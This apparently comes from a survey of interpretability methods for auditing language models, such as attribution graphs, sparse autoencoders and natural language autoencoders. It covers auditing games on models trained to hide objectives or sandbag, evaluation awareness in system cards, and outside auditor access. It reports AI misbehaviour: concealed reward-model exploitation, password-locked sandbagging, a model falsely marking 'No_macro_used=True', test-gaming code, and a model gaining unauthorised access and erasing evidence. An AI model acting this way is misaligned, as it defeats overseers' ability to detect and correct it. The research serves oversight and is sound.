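To answer a query about a regularity, an auditor has to find the steps by which some features produce others. A sparse autoencoder isn't enough, because it rebuilds an activation without describing how the model computed it. A transcoder instead learns to imitate a feed-forward component. It has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the component's input and predicts its output, y. If ŷ is the prediction, training minimises

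loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × penalty

The latents stand in for the component's neurons, so an auditor can calculate how much one latent contributes to another in a later layer. Along the direct path through the residual stream, the contribution is the first latent's strength times the dot product of its output direction and the second latent's input weights. For example, if the strength is 2, the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the weights are (1, 0.5), the contribution is 2 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 2.

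An attribution graph links these contributions from the prompt's tokens, through the active latents, to one output token. Researchers usually keep only the strongest links. They also fix the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values for that prompt. This makes the contributions easy to add up, but the graph doesn't show why the model attended to those tokens. Each graph describes only one prompt, so an auditor who suspects a general rule needs to look for the same steps in graphs for other prompts.

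These graphs leave some of a model's computation unexplained, and no single figure measures how much. In 2025, Ameisen and others at Anthropic replaced a model's feed-forward components with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several later feed-forward components. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. They therefore add the transcoders' errors to each graph as extra nodes, which makes the graph match the original output but doesn't explain what those nodes represent. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

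### The rigged calculator

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found through automated tests that the model sometimes ignored wrong or surprising tool outputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a case where a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also required it to report results accurately.

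Opus might have planned to mislead the user about the tool, or it might have worked out the answer itself and repeated it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first used a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations. The descriptions suggested that Opus had calculated 491 before calling the tool and then returned to that answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer, not earlier. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

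An attribution graph then used gradients to estimate how features from a sparse autoencoder affected the answer. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the original problem, before any tool output existed. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. When Opus wrote its final answer, it attended to both places, but more strongly to the one with its own earlier answer.

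The graph is good evidence about where 491 came from, because it links specific features to the answer and doesn't rely on the text descriptions. It is weaker evidence about the model's failure to mention 492, because that is a separate behaviour from choosing 491 and the graph covers only the choice. The method can also miss things, so finding no earlier references to deception doesn't rule them out.

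A direct test would ablate the "ends with 91" features on the original problem and check whether the answer changes to 492. As a control, the auditor could ablate unrelated features that are equally active. An auditor could also use a calculation too hard for Opus to do without the tool. If Opus then output the rigged result, this would support the explanation that it had been relying on its own earlier answer.

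### Decomposing the weights

Attribution graphs start from activations, so they cover only the prompts somebody runs. Parameter decomposition instead tries to split the weights into simpler parts, each carrying out one mechanism. For example, the table of weights with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two others:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
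| Part A | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Part B | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

For the input (1, 1), part A produces the whole output, (4, 4), and part B produces zero. For the input (1, −1), part B produces the whole output, (2, −2). Only one part matters for each of these inputs, although the original table has no zeros. Training adjusts the parts so that they add up to the original weights and only a few matter for any one input.

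Braun and others demonstrated this on toy networks in January 2025. Later that year, Bushnaq and others introduced a version that removes random amounts of the parts it marks as unnecessary for an input and checks that the output stays the same. Christensen and Riggs then applied a version to GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million weights. They found parts related to concepts such as golf and basketball, but this is far from a full account of even that small model.

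Developers could also train models from the start to have weights that are easier to understand. In November 2025, Gao and others at OpenAI trained transformers with nearly all their weights set to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks such as closing a quotation mark in Python code, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. They said it was still an open challenge to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Ordinary language models have billions. An auditor also can't retrain a finished model this way without creating a different model. Gao and others had some early success in linking sparse models to existing ordinary models, which would be more useful for auditing if it worked at a larger scale.

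## Experiments on finding hidden behaviour

Researchers have mostly tested probes, dictionaries and verbalizers on questions whose answers they already knew. A real audit is harder because the auditor has to decide what to ask and which of many odd findings matter. Auditing games test whether auditors can do this. One group trains a model organism to have a hidden behaviour, and a second group tries to find it without knowing how the first group trained the model.

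### The reward-model game

Marks and others at Anthropic ran a game of this kind in March 2025, concerning a weakness in how developers train chatbots. During training, a second model, called a reward model, imitates human judgement to score the chatbot's responses, and the chatbot learns to write responses that score highly. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

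In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers invented 52 errors, or biases, in how reward models score responses. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents about these biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited biases left out of this second stage. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except the claim that reward models favoured them, so this is good evidence that the model had learned a general aim of scoring highly rather than 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it never to reveal why it behaved this way.

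Four teams then investigated the model. After some open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams answered correctly, but the fourth, which had no access to the training data or the model's internals, did not.

The teams chatted with the model and asked it to rate its own character, and it rated itself 8.5 for sycophancy. They also used prefilling, one of several elicitation techniques that can get a model to reveal more than it does in ordinary conversation. Some teams searched the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the full list there or ask the model about reward-model biases.

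### What the SAE contributed

The best-performing team found those documents after one researcher worked with the SAE for 90 minutes. The team gave the model a general prompt about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active latents until one led to passages about reward-model biases. At first, this seemed to show that the team had used the SAE to extract hidden knowledge from the model.

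Anthropic then tried the same prompt in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query and doesn't use the audited model's activations. The search found the documents just as effectively. The prompt and the documents were both about unintended behaviour in AI systems, so the SAE may only have matched their topics.

The SAE did better than the search in another test. When the researchers used the model's chocolate omelette recipe as the search query, they got other recipes. But the latents that were active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model biases, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. The SAE therefore linked this behaviour to its cause, which the search could not do. However, the researchers already knew the answer, so the test doesn't show that an auditor would have picked those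 latents out from the ones about cooking.

Anthropic attributes the fourth team's failure to its lack of training data. That is plausible, given how the other teams succeeded, but the fourth team also lacked the SAE, so we can't tell from its result whether the missing data or the missing SAE explains the failure. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

### The same model under AI agents

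Human auditors can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Bricken and others therefore gave the game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. They report that the agent won 13% of the time. It tended to stick to its early hypotheses, so they ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%.

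Pooling helped less than it might have. If each run independently has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs will succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten 75% of the time. The agents may have repeated one another's mistakes, or the combining step may have missed some correct answers. The 42% success rate could also overestimate how well the agent would do on a new model, because the researchers had developed it on this same game.

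Bricken and others concluded that both the interpretability tools and the semantic search were key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism, and failed with one trained on text that didn't include the made-up documents. An SAE that needs those documents is of limited use to auditors, who either don't have them or can search them directly.

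Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same model in 2026 to test their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. They trained an NLA and an SAE only on generic data and gave them to agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent succeeded if it established that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

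| Auditor | Training data | Internal tool | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human teams, 2025 | Yes | SAE, used by some teams | 3 of 3 |
| One human team, 2025 | No | None | 0 of 1 |
| One agent, 2025 | Yes | SAE | 13% |
| Many agents combined, 2025 | Yes | SAE | 42% |
| One agent, 2026 | No | NLA | 12–15% |
| One agent, 2026 | No | None, or tools other than an NLA | Under 3% |

The 2025 and 2026 percentages are not directly comparable because the two studies used different auditor models and supporting software, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the grading to give more credit for evidence from model internals. The comparison within the 2026 study is much fairer.

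In a typical success, the agent noticed a habit such as adding chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found descriptions of the habit as a known reward-model bias. The SAE gave the agents latents for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA helped agents explain the habits they found, but it didn't help them find significantly more.

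The NLA had two advantages that an outside auditor might not be able to reproduce. First, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at a layer where earlier work on this model had already found a latent for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned specific habits but not reward models. Second, the NLA's verbalizer began as a copy of the model organism, so its weights already contained knowledge of the made-up study. The verbalizer might therefore mention reward-model biases even when the activation it is describing doesn't represent them, which could be tested by giving it activations from the original Haiku 3.5. This might not matter to an auditor who only wants to learn the secret, but such a description would be poor evidence about what the model was representing as it wrote the recipe.

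With access to all the training data, agents with an NLA again won more often than those without, while the SAE still made no reliable difference. Agents did better when they could search only the pretraining text, which contained the made-up documents, but the NLA gave no benefit there. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages of training, apparently because they expected misbehaviour to come from there.

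### An open copy of the model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents. They then trained it to prefer responses that exploited more of the biases and, in a final stage, to hide its aim.

Two elicitation techniques, user-persona sampling and third-person sampling, revealed reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but in close to 0% of samples from this copy. Automated questioning of the copy also failed, even when the questioner knew the secret.

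The researchers then used Goodfire's public SAE for the same Llama model, which had not been trained on the made-up documents. They ranked latents by total activation at the start of the assistant's replies and examined the top 20. One of them, latent 30277, was active when the model quoted a country's population unnecessarily, added pointless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged the user to vote. It was also active on the made-up documents.

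This suggests that a generic SAE can sometimes reveal a connection between planted habits. But in the original Llama, the latent was active mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, so a label based on that text could easily have led an auditor to ignore it. The researchers recognised its significance partly because they knew the list of biases. They didn't run an auditing game, and they say they don't know whether the latent would have helped a team find the aim.

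### AuditBench

A tool that works on one model organism may depend on a peculiarity of that model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, were obvious, while others, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in certain contexts.

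The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. Half the models learned from conversations in which the assistant displayed the behaviour, and half from 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained the models not to reveal their behaviour, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave a model good answers to imitate, while a method called KTO also gave it bad answers to avoid. Training on 14 behaviours with four combinations of methods produced 56 models.

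The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could converse with the model in all 13 settings and had an extra tool in 12 of them. At the end of each run, it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per model in each setting, for a total of 11,648 runs.

Conversation alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were elicitation techniques that didn't read the model's activations: text completion (58.0%), user-persona sampling (53.2%) and prefilling (51.6%). Each used a second language model to write varied inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, these techniques did no better than conversation.

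Text completion succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall, but its success rate varied widely between models. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models trained on conversations. The high rates probably reflect a good match between this technique and one way of planting behaviour, because the plain text it produces resembles the documents those models learned from.

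White-box tools also did best on models trained on documents, but only on those that had learned concealment through SFT:

| Behaviour learned from | Concealment learned through | Average effect of five white-box tools, compared with conversation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | SFT | Almost no change, at about 34% |
| Documents | KTO | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
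| Conversations | KTO | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

Activation oracles and one form of steering were the best of the five, each beating conversation on eight of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little overall on any of the four groups. Steering towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those faults.

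These results are a poor measure of what white-box access could achieve. The SAE tool, for example, showed the agent latents from 50 generic prompts. One planted behaviour was adding flaws to reward-function code, which may leave little sign until someone asks for such code. None of the tools subtracted the original Llama's activations, although this kind of comparison had identified the aim of fine-tuning in most of an earlier set of model organisms.

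### Why good evidence may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools surfaced relevant evidence without making the agent more successful, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. An SAE helped most clearly with a model that had learned from documents to be sceptical about regulating AI. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs through conversation alone, and in eight when it also had the SAE. The SAE showed it latents about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy until it noticed the bias.

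That is a big improvement, but the researchers picked the case as an illustration from hundreds of combinations of models and tools, and the model was one of 12 they had used to develop the tools. Other tools helped even more. Activation oracles led to 14 successes, and prefilling and text completion led to 15 each when a second model wrote the inputs.

Another model, when given impossible programming problems, wrote code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The SAE again gave the agent relevant latents, including one about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the behaviour. Asking about the topic had been enough to bring out the bias in the regulation case, but here the agent also had to think of a particular kind of cheating and set a problem that would reveal it.

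In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a second model, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also draw an agent away from a better approach. One tool provided transcripts from Petri, an automated system that puts a model through many test conversations. Agents that read summaries of these transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with summaries identified models that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that could only converse with the model. But they identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 for the conversation-only agents.

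An AuditBench score therefore depends on the agent's judgement as well as on the information a tool provides. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents become more capable. Until then, a tool can do well when tested on its own and still not help an agent, so a low score doesn't show that the tool's output is useless.

### Internal evidence from the wrong case

An auditor might also rely on internal evidence unrelated to the case. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested for this by shuffling the evidence. The auditor, a small language model called Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote reports on 60 passages from AI policy documents. It received each passage with different packages of evidence, some of which contained SAE labels, logit-lens results and other internal evidence from Gemma 2 2B, a second model that had processed the passage. In the shuffled package,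 this evidence came from a different passage. The auditor was instructed to cite only evidence that directly supported a finding, and wasn't told about the shuffling.

The auditor cited almost as many pieces of evidence from the shuffled packages as from the correct ones, averaging 9.65 and 10.13 per report. It cited 95.9% of the SAE entries in the shuffled packages. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Of the 60 reports with shuffled evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

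The reports could be correct because the auditor still had the passage and could answer from that. Someone reading one of them might easily credit the internal evidence for conclusions that came from the text. The reviewers' scores for the correctly matched packages were:

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
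| Notes and quotations from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Internal evidence alone made the reports worse, even when it came from the right passage. Internal evidence and notes together were slightly more useful than the notes alone, but the combination also contained about seven times as many pieces of evidence, so the internal evidence may not be the reason for the improvement.

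This doesn't show that people, or more capable agents, would trust shuffled evidence. The task also differed from a search for hidden behaviour, where no passage contains the answer. But the same control would be useful there. If an agent reached the same conclusion with latents from another model, the audited model's latents could not have been the reason for its conclusion.

### Telling bad models from good ones

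Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, as did the one in the reward-model game, so neither experiment could measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models for this reason. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

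At the UK AI Security Institute, a red team trained five models from Llama 3.3 70B. Two of them sandbagged, doing worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign. The red team could also add harmless distractions, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests. For comparison, it had a weaker model that it knew was benign.

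In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could study transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, accusing all three benign models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. That is a bad result for a serious attempt at an audit, but coin flips would do at least that badly about 19% of the time, so it isn't strong evidence that the methods were worse than guessing.

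The probes were the most promising part of this phase. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many of the tests, which the black-box methods failed to do. But they also gave false alarms on benign models with distracting habits such as double negatives. The blue team had trouble calibrating the probes and checking their results, so when the probe results and the transcripts conflicted, the team found it hard to know which to trust. The red team had made the transcripts misleading by training the sandbaggers to imitate the outputs of a weaker model.

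In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration from a test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved benign models too, so the blue team still classified only two of the five correctly. These errors may not matter to a developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do, since the training recovers the hidden ability even if no one can prove the model was hiding it.

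Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs and probes aimed specifically at sandbagging only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. These showed some promise, but the researchers didn't find strong evidence that the blue team would have won with them. An auditor who knows the answers can try many latents or settings and keep whichever separates the sandbaggers from the rest, which the blue team couldn't do during the game.

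Auditors did much better when the models weren't trained to hide anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit methods on three models trained to sabotage the company openly and two benign ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither benign model. Five models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, but the result suggests that concealment accounts for much of the difficulty in the other games.

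### Does planted behaviour resemble the real thing?

Researchers plant behaviour so that they can check the auditors' answers against a known one. Undesired behaviour that arises in ordinary training could be harder or easier to find than planted behaviour.

Hidden behaviour that was not planted by narrow fine-tuning could be harder to find because it may be spread more widely through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their narrow fine-tuning probably changed a small, interpretable part of Llama's representations. The earlier work on activation differences supports this concern, since mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. The reward-model game was also unusually convenient because a small set of documents explained everything. Its auditors knew there was something to find, so they had good reason to continue after an unsuccessful first day.

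Ordinary training could also produce behaviour that is easier to find. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about doing so in its written output. It may not represent what it is doing as sandbagging, which would leave a deception probe with little to detect. A model that worked out for itself that it should fail a test might leave more evidence, although it might also resist attempts to recover its abilities. Most of the other model organisms were specially trained not to disclose their behaviour, and a developer would have no reason to train an ordinary model that way.

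Some model organisms resemble natural misbehaviour more closely than others. Chatbots learn to exploit errors in real reward models, which probably contributes to their flattery of users. The model with 52 biases is therefore a realistic example of the general problem, even though the researchers invented its specific biases and taught them through documents. A model with a secret password is a more artificial stand-in for one that deliberately hides its abilities.

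The way researchers plant a behaviour can also change what the model learns. In the Llama copy of the reward-model game, preference training led the model to exploit biases that the researchers had left out of that training. Ordinary fine-tuning on high-scoring responses generalised less well. An auditor might therefore find a single underlying aim in the preference-trained model, while the fine-tuned model might have only a collection of habits.

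AuditBench shows that the results of testing an auditing tool depend heavily on how the test models were trained. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned their behaviour from documents and were trained to conceal it with SFT. They succeeded in only 22.2% on models that learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and were trained to conceal them with KTO. Because a change of training method can more than halve the success rate, these rates are not a reliable guide to how well the tools would find behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which way best approximates future models.

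Researchers have also investigated natural behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian to badly translated training examples, which suggests that a natural fault, like a planted one, can have an identifiable source in the data. But their investigation began with a visible symptom. For natural behaviour without one, there is no list of correct answers, so researchers cannot tell how many problems they have missed.

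## Use before release and access for outside auditors

Developers also query the internals of models they are about to release. They publish some of the results in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their abilities and risks. In recent cards, developers examine whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so in its output.

### Measuring unspoken awareness of tests

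Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this in Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. They used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), whose descriptions of activations often get details wrong. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had another model judge whether each description referred to being tested. One such description was enough to flag the transcript. The description "this is a safety evaluation context" counted, but mentions of the task's format, such as "Indian chemistry exam format", did not. The judge's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

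The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned being tested. It mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail scenario.

The researchers chose 5% because the NLA had also flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from ordinary use of Anthropic's coding tool, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate in ordinary use could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a score just above 5% is weak evidence that the model represented the conversation as a possible test.

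To check the measurement, the researchers changed things that ought to affect the model's belief about being tested:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | More transcripts flagged |
| Adding or subtracting a direction for "being tested" | Awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations tried both ways |
| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | Awareness was equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, though some differences were within noise |

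The steering result is the least informative of these. The researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so descriptions would probably mention tests more often whether or not the model believed it was being tested. The rewritten prompts are a better check because only the input changed. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab. But the new prompt also looks less like a benchmark, and the NLA's descriptions may reflect that difference rather than the model's belief.

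Even if the score tracks the model's belief that it is in a test, its size means little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes this 20% of the time. The score depends heavily on how many tokens they sample from each transcript. If 1.4% of tokens, scattered at random, had descriptions that mention a test, sampling 50 tokens would flag about half the transcripts and sampling 500 would flag nearly all of them, with no change in the model.

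The method can also miss a lot. In the blackmail scenario, more transcripts contained written remarks about testing than the NLA flagged, apparently because the remarks filled only a small part of responses thousands of tokens long. Even the descriptions of tokens next to a remark didn't mention it. The score is therefore useful for comparing evaluations or versions of a prompt, but not for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test.

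### Suppressing the signal

An auditor who finds that a model is aware of being tested will want to know whether this affects its behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes subtracting several directions for evaluation awareness while the model took safety tests. One direction came from the difference between describing the assistant as being tested and as talking with a user. As controls, the researchers subtracted directions derived from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

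Subtracting the testing direction reduced the model's written remarks about tests and moderately increased its misbehaviour in automated audits. Most of the increase came from the model helping users with misuse and following harmful system prompts. The other directions and the controls had much smaller effects.

Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus may behave better when it detects signs of a test, in which case ordinary tests understate how readily it would help with misuse. Alternatively, detecting these signs may be part of how Opus identifies misuse, in real use as well as in tests. Subtracting the direction while Opus responds to real attempts at misuse might distinguish between the two explanations. If Opus became more cooperative with these requests too, the second explanation would look more likely.

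On three other tests, including blackmail, misbehaviour stayed near zero even with the directions subtracted. Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, to look for unspoken awareness of being tested in the blackmail test. Subtracting the testing direction nearly eliminated written remarks about being tested, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common. The experiment therefore couldn't show what Opus would do if it had no suspicion at all.

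Without any steering, the oracle found very high rates of unspoken awareness on the blackmail test, while the NLA found less awareness than the model expressed in writing. Both methods read 50 random tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any one of them indicated awareness. Either the oracle overcounts, perhaps because its question suggests the answer, or the NLA leaves out a lot. An auditor with only one of these tools could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

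The card also reports a comparison of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers looked at the sparse autoencoder latents whose activity had changed most. Latents for AI in science fiction had become less active on tests of misbehaviour, and latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active on honesty tests. Neither change worried Anthropic. The same method had previously revealed a large rise in evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it can reveal concerning changes. But it covers only the latents that changed most and that a person could interpret.

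### Later system cards

Anthropic used internal evidence more widely for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on that model's system card, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during training and monitored latents for deception, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Researchers can monitor far more text this way than they could read, but only for concepts that have a latent.

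Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from the same model's training. Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that run several commands. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. NLA descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model had written nothing about a grader. An auditor could see from the script alone that the line was false, so the NLA added only a possible motive, which is much harder to verify.

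Bazzani and Mossing describe another case, in which an early version of Mythos Preview gained access rights it shouldn't have had and then removed the evidence. In the NLA descriptions, the cleanup was an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found NLA descriptions that referred to a grader, though there was no mention of one in the prompt or the model's output. Bazzani and Mossing say that auditors commonly use NLAs before release, but both their examples come from Anthropic, where Mossing works, and don't show how common the practice is elsewhere.

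Developers can also disagree with their own measurements. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 wrote about being tested more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos did. Data from Petri, the automated testing system, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that this result was wrong. Outsiders can't rerun the comparison on Anthropic's transcripts, so they have to trust the company's judgement.

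Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 devotes about five of its more than 190 pages to white-box analysis. They appear in a section on how reliable the rest of the safety assessment is, which seems a sensible use for this kind of evidence. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, contributed some of the card's results, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

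### What an outsider could query

An outside auditor might have anything from a chat window to a full copy of the model. Each level in this table usually includes those above it:

| Access | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Text | Testing behaviour with prompts |
| Token probabilities | Checking how close the model came to a different answer |
| Activations | Applying probes and dictionaries |
| Gradients and editable activations | Steering, ablation, patching and attribution graphs |
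| Fine-tuning | Trying to recover abilities the model may be hiding |
| Full weights | Running any method, including ones the developer didn't anticipate |

An auditor would need the last level of access to build an NLA as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, because the NLA's verbalizer starts as a complete copy of the model. Access to training data and internal documents is separate, so an auditor could have all the weights and no training data, or the reverse.

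Even with text access, auditors can't be entirely sure what they are testing. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the chat interface that ordinary users see and the API, which lets programs send requests to a model. Average accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Changing the API's settings and adding publicly circulated copies of the chat products' system prompts didn't reliably remove the gap.

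Wang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause because developers generally don't reveal which checkpoint produced a reply. The same uncertainty would affect an audit of a model's internals. If a developer supplied activations from one checkpoint and deployed another, the results might not apply to the model people use.

In 2024, Casper and others argued that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. With access to weights, activations and gradients, auditors can search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, study how the model produces them, and fine-tune the model to find hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to have information about training and the developer's own test results, so they could decide what to look for. The 2025 auditing game fits this argument, since the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals or training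 data.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, list trade secrets and private or sensitive information among developers' reasons to refuse access. They also note that outsiders have used even ordinary API access to work out properties of models, extract training data, train imitations and find ways around safeguards. Stolen weights would be worse, because the developer couldn't withdraw access to a copy or monitor how people used it.

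### Running an auditor's code remotely

A developer can let an auditor query a model's activations without handing over its weights. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and others described two tools that together make this possible. NNsight is a programming library for reading and changing a model's activations, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs code written with NNsight on its own computers.

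To measure the strength of a deception direction at layer 20, an auditor can write code that takes the dot product of that layer's activation with the direction and saves the result. NNsight records these steps without running them and sends them to NDIF. NDIF runs the model on the auditor's prompt, carries out the steps at layer 20, and returns the saved result. The code can also replace the activation before the model continues, so the auditor can steer or ablate a feature and compare the outputs.

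NDIF serves researchers who want to study models with public weights but lack the hardware to run them. A developer could offer a similar interface to a private model, but would have to worry about what users could learn from the returned numbers.

An auditor who can read a model's activations can use them to work out its weights. For example, if part of the model multiplies two numbers by two secret weights and adds the results, and the auditor sees that (1, 1) produces 3 and (1, −1) produces 1, the weights must be 2 and 1. The same algebra works for a larger table of weights. If the table takes 4,096 inputs, an auditor who can read both the inputs and the outputs needs 4,096 sufficiently different activations to recover all of it. In 2024, Carlini and others recovered the final table of weights from two small OpenAI models for under $20, using only an ordinary API.

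Limiting how much data leaves the server would make copying the model much harder. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while a single probe score for each of a million replies takes up about 4 megabytes. But a limit of a few megabytes would also stop an auditor from downloading the huge sets of activations needed to train a dictionary, so the developer would have to let the auditor train it on the server.

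Activations from real conversations can also reveal what users wrote. NLA descriptions sometimes quote the original text word for word, so supplying only the activations wouldn't make the conversations anonymous. The auditor's prompts aren't private either, because the server receives all of them. A developer who kept those prompts could train the next model to pass the same tests.

### Trading access for data and compute

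More access is only one way to improve an audit. Goyal and colleagues varied access along with the auditor's data and computing power. In each test, the auditor was a small neural network. They measured access by the number of layers it could read, data by the number of queries or examples it received, and computing power by the number of weights it had.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. For auditors with at least 10,000 weights, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger auditor reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to more layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

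We should expect this, because the gap is a property of the outputs. Suppose a model approves half of each group. If an auditor simply compares approval rates using 50 queries per group, sampling error will typically put the estimate off by about 0.10. The auditor could halve that error by using four times as many queries, without reading the hidden layers.

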